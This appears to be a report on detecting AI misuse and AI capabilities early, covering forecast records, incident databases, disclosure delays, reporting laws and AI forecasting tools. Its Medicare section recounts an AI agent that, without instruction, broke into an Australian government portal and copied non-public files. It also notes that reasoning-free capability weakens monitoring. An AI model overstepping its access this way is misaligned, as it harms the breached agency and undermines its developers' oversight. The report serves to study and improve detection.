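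An index also doesn't show which specific abilities need attention. GPT-6 Astra scored above the earlier trend, but a narrower test showed one reason to worry about it. A group of researchers measures the length of problem that models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Safety staff often read that reasoning to check what a model is doing, so an AI that needs it less is harder to supervise. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at about that level already. The researchers' forecast was years too late, but they noticed the jump because they had built a test for this ability.

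## Has anyone detected AI misuse early?

Experts foresaw most of the common kinds of AI misuse, sometimes a year or more before the first known case. People have been slower to discover actual cases, even though misuse, unlike a new AI ability inside a company, usually has victims. In the best documented case, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government did not find out for 12 weeks.

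### Two forecasts of misuse

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to consider how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described 19 scenarios, most of them set in the next five years. They warned that these were not definitive forecasts and that some might not be technically possible within that time.

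University College London (UCL) held a similar workshop in February 2019. According to *AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020), the participants came from universities, companies, the police, government and the security agencies. They ranked 20 crimes that AI could assist over the next 15 years. UCL's announcement, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), gives the four criteria: how much harm the crime could do, how much criminals could gain, how easy it would be and how hard it would be to stop.

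| Prediction | Who made it | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with cloned voices or faked video | Both (first on UCL's list) | Frauds from 2019, now common |
| Phishing messages tailored to each victim | Both (UCL: high concern) | Common since about 2023 |
| Automated hacking | Both (UCL: medium concern) | A mostly automated espionage campaign in 2025, widespread criminal use in 2026 |
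| Fake news and faked political videos | Both (UCL: high concern) | Frequent, usually with little measurable effect |
| AI surveillance of dissidents | 2018 report | Already under way in China in 2018 |
| Copying a company's model by questioning it repeatedly | 2018 report | A regular problem for AI companies |
| Terrorist attacks with robots or driverless vehicles | Both (UCL: high concern for vehicles) | No well-known case, though armies use AI-guided drones |
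| Attacks that make other people's AI systems fail | Both (UCL: high concern) | Many demonstrations by researchers, few known cases of serious harm |

Six of the eight predictions came true, but the categories are broad and a few of the predicted events were already close to happening. How much the two groups added depends on whether other specialists were making the same predictions.

Voice cloning is the 2018 report's clearest success. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why cloned voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones, and warned that people would use them to impersonate others. *Warning*, a study of how well people recognise cloned speech, describes two early frauds. In 2019 the head of a British firm sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier after a call from someone who sounded like his boss. In 2020 callers used a cloned voice to ask a bank manager in Hong Kong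 for $35 million and got at least $400,000 of it. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with faked colleagues, a possibility the 2018 report had also included. By 2026 criminals were using the same trick against ordinary families. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) describes grandparents who get a distressing call, apparently from a grandchild who needs money.

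The first of these frauds took place in March 2019, 13 months after the report came out, so the report gave useful warning. But it had no lead over specialists, because Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up that made voice-cloning software, had already listed fraud among the dangers on its website in April 2017.

UCL's workshop met a month before that fraud but did not publish its ranking until August 2020, a year after newspapers had covered the case. The ranking could still help a police force decide which of 20 possible crimes to prioritise, and its choice of impersonation as the most worrying has held up well. In *Warning*, listeners recognised cloned speech only 73% of the time, which supports the participants' view that impersonation would be hard to stop.

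The workshop did worse with hacking. It put cyberattacks that use machine learning in the middle group, below driverless vehicles used as weapons. So far, a police force that followed this ranking would have spent money on driverless vehicles that was better spent on cyberattacks. The forecast runs to about 2035, though, so attacks with driverless vehicles may still happen.

Brundage and colleagues emphasized hacking more, and their reasoning was good. They argued that AI would remove the usual trade-off between attacking many people crudely and attacking a few people well, and that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), now describes much the same change, with chatbots supplying the language, design and programming skills that criminals used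 to need.

Here too, ordinary specialists had already seen the danger. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected someone to use AI in attacks within a year. When the report came out, its contributors knew of no publicly documented case, so the respondents had probably expected attacks too soon.

### Harms on neither list

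Both lists also omit chatbots that reinforce their users' delusions. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, but Tech Policy Press reported that eight American states sued OpenAI a year later, alleging among other things that it had encouraged delusions.

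Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate attempts to hurt someone, so delusions linked to chatbots fell outside their remit. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist in Denmark, anticipated this harm in August 2023, when he asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. Newspapers and magazines began to report such cases widely in spring 2025, more than a year and a half later. Østergaard relied on his knowledge of psychosis and some experience of talking to a chatbot, not on a scanning procedure.

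The same limit on the report's remit excluded AI agents that break into computers without being told to. Brundage and colleagues knew about unintended harms and referred readers to AI safety research on them. That was a reasonable division of labour, but an official who read only the misuse report would not have been ready for the Medicare breach.

Missing sexual deepfakes is harder to excuse, since they are a deliberate misuse and were already happening. Reddit users were sharing fake pornographic videos of actresses in late 2017, and the journalist Samantha Cole reported on them that December, two months before the 2018 report appeared. None of the report's 19 scenarios mentions them, and UCL's list of 20 crimes has no entry for them. The problem has since grown, and in January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot Grok had produced about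 three million sexualised images in 11 days. Both workshops drew on security specialists, who may have been thinking more about banks, ministers and soldiers than about private women.

Help with biological weapons is also missing from both lists. Anthropic now treats it as one of the main forms of misuse, and in September 2026 WDBO carried an Associated Press report that the company had blocked research that could have led to such weapons. People outside the company can't tell how far that research would have got.

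Between them, a psychiatrist, a journalist and AI safety researchers, all outside the workshops, had publicly noticed at least three of these four harms before most people did. None of them noticed all three, and an official who wanted to hear from each would have had to know whom to ask. A panel with more varied members might have filled this gap.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies are now often the first to detect misuse of their own models. Software flags suspicious activity, and investigators then look for links between accounts, ban the users and decide whom to tell. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found these accounts through automated checks and investigation.

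Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and the copying of its models. In one case, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body. In another, suspected members of a criminal group took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled people even a year earlier.

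Two contributors to the 2018 report, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. The workshop may have done some good by influencing them, though both were presumably worried about misuse before they took part.

These reports are a limited record of detection. Anthropic chooses cases that are notable and new, and says they are not typical. It doesn't say how much misuse it later found it had missed, so nobody can work out what share of misuse its monitoring catches. The cases do give some hints about how well the monitoring works. Attackers used one company's stolen access to Claude for about three weeks. Microsoft also published a report on part of the Russian group's activity in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report.

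Companies also cannot monitor open-weight models in this way, and stricter checks on closed models may push criminals towards them.

Other channels find misuse through its victims. National cyber agencies hear from the organisations they help and from security firms. Privacy regulators count the data breaches that companies must report to them. Police, banks and journalists hear from people who have lost money, and a few groups, such as the forecasters at Sentinel, search social media. These channels cover harm from any model, but it is often unclear whether AI was involved. For example, a persuasive fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

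### How incident databases collect cases

Two public databases collect known cases. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and accepts links to news stories and other reports from anyone. An editor checks that each report describes harm, or a near miss, in which an AI system allegedly played a part, then adds it to an existing incident or creates a new one. The editor also records who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Researchers can add further labels, such as the type of harm and whether it was intended. The database holds more than 1,000 incidents.

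The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor mainly uses software to scan about 150,000 English-language news articles a day, group those about the same event and classify them. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. The hazard category matters for early warning because it covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

Neither database can normally learn of a case before someone publishes it. Victims have to realise that something is wrong, suspect AI, and tell someone who is willing to make it public. Firms are often too embarrassed to do so. The Hong Kong bank fraud took place in January 2020, and the public learned of it 21 months later, when *Forbes* found it in an American court document. Faster software would have shortened that delay by a few days at most.

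The counts are also hard to interpret. If the number of incidents doubles, AI may be doing more harm, or reporters may have become more interested in it. The databases will also under-represent harm in countries with few English-language reporters. To study detection, a researcher needs to know when the harm in each case began, when anyone first noticed it, and when the victim and the public were told. The databases give the date of the incident and the dates of the articles, but usually not what happened in between.

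Incident collections are more useful for checking a forecast than for making one. A panel could seal its list of expected harms today and compare it in five years with the incidents other people had collected. Neither workshop has been tested this way.

### Four cases, from the first sign to the public

| Case | Began | Who noticed first | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice fraud on a British firm | March 2019 | The victim | August 2019 | About 5 months |
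| Espionage campaign using Claude | Unknown | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | About 2 months from detection |
| Breach of a Medicare portal in Australia | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | By 24 September 2026 | About 14 weeks |
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks | September 2026 | Unclear | November 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign through its own monitoring. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach* reports that the attackers, who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, tried to get into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic says it spent about ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and telling the affected organisations as it went, so those organisations did not have to wait two months to find out. This is the best example of early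 detection among the four, though we can't tell how early it was because we don't know when the campaign began.

An OpenAI agent carried out the Medicare breach without anyone asking it to, so the breach was not misuse in the ordinary sense. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament. The agent tried and failed to get private data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and took public and non-public files.

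| Stage | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Until OpenAI told Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | About 19 September | 9 |
| Until the public heard | By 24 September | About 5 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so it was not monitoring this agent closely enough to catch the intrusion as it happened. Services Australia does not appear to have noticed it. OpenAI's warning went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, which may explain the slow response.

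*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks but none designed to recognise this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider the wider consequences early on. The delay after the message was opened was therefore partly a failure of judgment. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's announcement on 24 September and the prime minister's criticism of OpenAI's response.

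The last case is a trend, which is harder to date. Nippon.com reported in November 2026 that Japan's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. Japanese organisations must normally send a first report within three to five days of discovering a breach, so anyone watching the daily count could have seen the change by the middle of October.

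But the count alone could not have shown the cause. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. A single attack can also produce many reports. When criminals attacked a Japanese supplier of personnel software in 2023, its customers filed about 3,000 reports. An official who saw the October figures would have needed to check for a similar attack before raising an alarm about AI.

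Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of the broader trend on 24 November. According to CyberScoop, the centre said attacks had risen markedly since September and attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre thought the methods were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new.

Anthropic had given a good early warning in November 2025, when it described the espionage campaign and said that less experienced groups would probably become able to do the same. Given how quickly open models were catching up with closed ones in cyber ability, this suggested that many more attackers would have such tools by about mid-2026. The warning came ten months before the rise, and it came from watching accounts rather than from a panel of experts. However, it gave no date or probability, and organisations that read it still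 had to decide how urgently to repair their systems.

### Would reporting laws shorten the delays?

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit for developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to a November 2026 article by The Paypers. A similar law in Illinois takes effect the same day. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

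The Medicare dates give an idea of what such a deadline could achieve. Suppose each limit had applied to OpenAI's notice to Australia, counting from 12 August:

| Deadline | Days until the government knew | Days until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 83 | 97 |
| 15 days | 69 | 83 |
| 72 hours | 57 | 71 |

Even the stricter deadline would have removed only 26 of the 97 days, because it could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach or the two weeks the Australian government took to react. It might still be worth having, because those 26 days would have mattered a great deal if the agent had left a way in for others.

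These laws would probably not have shortened this delay. California's definition covers the loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. None of these categories clearly covers an agent that copies files from a foreign health agency, the espionage campaign, a cloned-voice fraud or a general rise in attacks. New York modelled its final text on California's, so it is likely to have similar gaps.

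The reports also go to the state, not to the victim. California keeps them confidential and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. A report would have helped Services Australia only if California officials had passed it on. AI incidents have no equivalent of the WHO, which every country must notify of a serious outbreak.

Australia may go further. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) covers the government's plans. PM&C's review recommended considering requiring reports, by set deadlines, of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents, even if no one was hurt. That definition would have covered the Medicare breach, but it would also produce many more reports of minor events, and the new regulator would need enough staff to read them.

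A deadline that starts at discovery is also weak because a company can avoid it by not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old records, and the search led to a parliamentary inquiry and weeks of bad publicity. Another company might decide that it is safer not to search. Illinois's auditors could help if they ask how often a developer checks what its agents have done. A law could also require the search, for example by making developers do a monthly review of every agent run that reached an outside computer. For the Medicare breach, a monthly review could have cut the longest stage from 54 days to about 30, and a daily review could have cut it to almost nothing.

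## Can AI systems do the scanning?

Software can do much of the work of a scan, and by mid-2026 AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions with a clear answer and a date. But most of the evidence is about events already defined by somebody, such as protests, or research topics that already had a following. It is much less clear whether AI finds important developments that nobody has listed.

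### From a pile of documents to a short list

An automated scan follows roughly the same steps as a panel. Software collects papers, patents, news stories or social media posts and groups them by topic, usually by the words or citations they share. It then ranks the groups by how fast they are growing or how unusual their combinations of ideas are. People review the highest-ranked groups and decide which ones matter.

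Older systems mostly work by counting, so they detect a topic only after a fair number of documents mention it. The European scanning project had this problem with its text-mining tools. A language model can instead check whether a single document fits a description in ordinary words, such as "an AI system doing something its operator did not intend". It can therefore pick out one odd report before the subject has a name or keywords.

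### Forecasting protests

A system called EMBERS began forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012, according to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014). It used news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates. Each warning gave the date and city of a protest, what kind of people would protest and why. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which also sponsored the forecasting tournaments, funded the work. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, listed each month's protests from leading newspapers, and the warnings were scored against that list, independently of the developers.

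Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report the results:

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead over the newspaper report | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the details, out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

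Few scans in any field have as good a record as EMBERS, but large protests are easier to foresee than most surprises because organisers have to tell people when and where to turn up. During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, about 68% of EMBERS's warnings came from the part of the system that looked for such announcements. A local reporter who followed the same unions and student groups could have known about the protests just as early.

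EMBERS forecast the growth of the Brazilian protests but missed their start, when a rise in bus fares set off long-standing anger. Some of its other misses had technical causes. It underestimated a one-day protest in Mexico in December 2014, probably in part because people advertised the date as "#1Dmx", which the software did not recognise as 1 December. In early 2015 the developers switched to date-reading software that did not support Portuguese, so they adapted its Spanish rules. EMBERS then missed a surge of protests in Brazil.

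A modern language model would probably read both kinds of date correctly, but the missed start is a harder problem. Muthiah and colleagues point out that software would have to identify which of many grievances is about to set off a crowd. They also doubt that it could have foreseen the rise of Islamic State, though they think it could track such a movement once it had begun.

### Predicting which research will grow

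IARPA's FUSE programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017, tried to detect emerging technologies two to five years ahead from papers and patents in English and Chinese. According to *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by FUSE's first manager, Dewey Murdick, the main difficulty was finding a defensible way to measure success. After consulting potential users, the programme settled on a minimum standard. At least a third of the items it flagged should become prominent, and it should flag at least half of all the items that did.

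Suppose 100 topics are about to take off. A system that just meets the standard would flag 150 topics, of which 50 would be right and 100 would be false alarms, and it would miss the other 50 that take off. Its score is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, false alarms and misses, which is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. Weather forecasters call this measure the critical success index. Klavans and colleagues say that three-day forecasts of extreme weather commonly score a little lower.

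Klavans and colleagues then tested a newer method against this standard. They used citations to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities and predicted which ones would increase their share of the world's papers by more than 8% a year for three years. The best predictors included how recent a community's papers were and whether its share was at its peak. In computing, 43% of the communities they flagged in 2014 grew that fast, compared with 5% of all computing communities. The method met the standard in six of nine broad fields.

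The method met the standard only for communities that already published at least 20 papers a year. When Klavans and colleagues included smaller communities, the overall score fell below 25% in every year they tested. They had reasons to exclude these communities, since a small one can appear to grow fast by adding two papers, and some may be artifacts of the sorting software. But new lines of research start small, so the method is weakest where early warning would be most valuable.

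Their forecasts for AI from 2018 show the same limitation. The top ten included image captioning, few-shot learning and convolutional neural networks, which already had more than 4,000 papers. An AI researcher would have learned little from the list. None of its labels named the transformer, the 2017 design that made ChatGPT possible, though "word embedding" was a related topic.

In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues extracted about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 AI papers and tried to predict which pairs that had never appeared together would do so within a few years. In up to 93% of comparisons, the best methods ranked a pair that later appeared together above one that did not.

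That performance is of limited use to a scanner, because only 1 to 3% of the pairs ended up in a paper together. A system this good might catch 85% of the true pairs while wrongly flagging 15% of the others. If 2% of ten million pairs are true, it would flag about 1.6 million, and roughly one in ten would be right. Most of the correct ones would still be unimportant, since two ideas can appear in the same paper without leading to anything.

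### A detector with sealed predictions

The best reported score comes from a company testing its own product. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a detector that lists 20 biomedical topics a year. A topic counts as a success if its yearly number of records triples within three years and reaches 100, which only 1.4% of topics do. For 2017 to 2022, 85 of the detector's 120 choices succeeded, while random choices from its own candidate pool would have produced about 27 successes.

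Gracia already knew these outcomes when developing the detector and keeps the method secret, so the score is weak evidence about future performance. The paper also reports that one revision seemed to improve the detector until Gracia found that the test had used data from after the forecast dates. In another check, the strength of the early signal was no better than chance at distinguishing 16 drugs that failed from 109 that survived. The detector may therefore be good at finding topics that will attract papers without showing which ones will lead to anything.

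Gracia has also sealed six lists with digital fingerprints, so that any later change can be detected, and will judge them in 2029 and 2030. The paper reports finding no company or public programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists. Such evaluations are rare, but the paper overlooks two: the conservation panel's ten-year review and Benaich's yearly grading of AI predictions.

### Sentinel's weekly brief

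Sentinel, a small non-profit, combines language models with human forecasters to watch for global catastrophes. Its software was processing about two million news items a week in 2024, roughly 40 times as many as Canada's GPHIN collected. It also monitors Twitter. The forecasters assess the items the software selects, estimate probabilities for the most worrying developments and publish a brief each week.

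*Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025) is the founders' account of an operation with five part-time forecasters and a budget of about $300,000 a year. That is far more than the conservation scan's £9,000 but much less than England's health scanning centre cost. The language models cost only about $500 a month. The founders wanted to add about 100,000 Reddit forums, at roughly 50 cents each for a shallow reading. Using a cheap model for the first pass and a better one only for the promising material can save money.

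The case for working this way is that plans based on one detailed picture of the future can miss what actually happens. For example, AI might matter first through autonomous drones rather than chatbots. A team that reads the news every week could notice this without having predicted it.

Sentinel reports a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.1777. Always saying 50% would score 0.25 on this scale, where scores are half as large as on the scale used in the forecasting tournaments. The founders caution that they have no clear comparison, because they do not choose questions by difficulty. A score of 0.1777 would show considerable skill if half of the events had happened, but if 23% had, someone who said 23% every time would have scored about the same.

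The score also doesn't measure detection, because it covers only the questions Sentinel chose to ask. The founders mention people whose chatbots fed their delusions as an example of what they watch for on Reddit, but they give no date for a first warning. In November 2025, they had only recently begun to process Reddit automatically. Newspapers had widely reported such cases months earlier, so the software could not have detected them first.

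Sentinel's briefs could still provide better evidence than most scans do, because they are public and dated. An evaluator could look up when specialists and newspapers first mentioned each AI development in the briefs.

Getting people to act is a separate problem. Sentinel originally planned a reserve team to respond to emergencies, but gave this lower priority in 2025 because it lacked money.

### What practitioners say

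Many other scanners now use language models, mostly in simpler ways. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports on a mid-2025 survey, conducted with the OECD, of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their foresight work. Of those users, 69% applied it to analysing or grouping trends and 60% to horizon scanning, so about 40% of all respondents used AI for scanning.

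Saving time was the most common benefit respondents saw in using AI, at 39%, while 7% mentioned better quality or broader coverage. Those who used AI only for simple research tasks thought it made them about 10 to 15% faster. The most common worry, at 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Some respondents also said that AI had trouble identifying unknown or unlikely signals, which exploratory scans are meant to find.

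These are opinions, and nobody checked them against what the tools found or missed. The respondents were using models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Still, the answers suggest that in most organisations AI sped up the existing scan but did not extend it to new places.

### How good are AI forecasters?

Metaculus, the forecasting site, compared ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions between January and April 2026. The professionals were ahead by an average of 1.25 points a question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

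100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A 20-point gap means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a 1.25-point gap means about 1% more. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot, though they had three days for each question and the bots had 90 minutes.

Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). People took the top two places in a recent Metaculus tournament and a bot came third, which Alexander considered too close to call. By late 2026, newer models had surpassed those used in both comparisons, so bots may well have overtaken people since.

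For a horizon scanner, an AI system's price may matter more than its ranking. Alexander asked one system how likely colds were to become half as common by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes and cost $8. Its estimate was 7%, compared with 8.8% from a rival system and 5 to 10% from a human superforecaster. At $8 each, the 2014 conservation panel could have had researched forecasts for all 81 of its submitted issues for about $650, before it cut any of them.

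Somebody still has to write the questions, and the forecasts may be least reliable for the strangest ones. Alexander notes that there is much less evidence about how AI handles long-term and weird events than about elections and wars. Two systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, was not persuaded.

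### What could go wrong

Language models learn from past text, so they may rank a familiar idea above a new one, as a panel may in its first round of screening. A model trained on many warnings about deepfakes can easily explain why the next one matters, but it may treat an odd technical result as a mistake.

Good forecasting practice can make an AI scanner more likely to miss surprises. The instructions for Metaculus's own bots include a reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for the tournament, where two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no". But a scanner that used the same instructions to choose what people should read would tend to throw out the rare changes it was meant to catch. It would be safer to use one set of instructions to find unusual items and another to estimate their probability.

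Many scanners may also share one model's blind spots. In a Metaculus survey of independent bot makers, the ten highest-placed respondents all used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Adding bots to a team stopped helping at about ten and then made the team worse, no doubt partly because the extra bots were weaker. Pooling worked for bird flu because the monitoring systems had found different events. Ten ministries that scan with the same model could agree and all miss the same thing. Using models from several companies should help, but less than one might expect if the companies trained them on much the same text.

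Cheap scanning also produces more false alarms, because important items make up a smaller share of the total as more items are scanned. Suppose 20 of the two million items in a week matter, and the filter wrongly passes one in 1,000 of the others. The forecasters would receive about 2,000 useless items and at most 20 useful ones. To cut the useless items to 80, the filter would have to reject 99.996% of them. Several passes by increasingly capable models can get closer to that figure, but each pass may also discard something important.

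### Reading what nobody has time to read

The best reply to these objections is that often nobody would read the material otherwise. Krenn and colleagues found that the monthly number of AI papers was doubling about every 23 months, and no panel can keep up. A panel member who submits five issues a year has ignored nearly everything published. Even a mediocre filter can help if it covers sources no member would have opened.

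For example, an AI system that read the Chinese technology press every day could have shown officials who do not read Chinese the early signs of DeepSeek's progress, though probably along with news of a dozen other companies that achieved less.

More reading does not help when nobody has published anything, as GPHIN's analysts found when they searched their files for earlier traces of COVID-19. It also does not help detect an AI model that its developers have kept secret.

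### Comparing scans with and without AI

None of the evaluations above compared what a group of scanners found with AI tools to what it found without them. Muthiah and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simple rule based on the previous three months, and EMBERS did better, even on unusually large waves of protest. They did not compare it with analysts who followed the same countries.

Gracia compared the detector with eight research funders. Of the detector's choices, 71% later met the test for rapid growth, compared with 21 to 36% of the 20 topics named most often in each funder's grants. But the comparison put the funders at a disadvantage, because they are not trying to pick topics whose paper counts will triple, and the topics with the most grants are often large already. Matching topic names to grant texts may have disadvantaged them further.

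Testing a language model on old documents may not show whether it can scan for surprises, because its training text may include what happened next. A model trained on text up to 2026 would probably pick DeepSeek out of a set of papers from May 2024, because its training text covers the events of January 2025. Holding back some topics does not solve this. CSET's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* sets aside a fifth of its research clusters for testing, but a test on other clusters from the same years can't show how well the method would work in a different future.

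A fair test therefore has to cover developments that have not happened yet. An existing panel could run one cheaply by giving an AI scanning tool to a random half of its members and sealing everyone's suggestions until judges could score them against an independent list. The organisers should also record how long each member spends, because a tool that finds the same issues in half the time is worth having even if it catches no more surprises.
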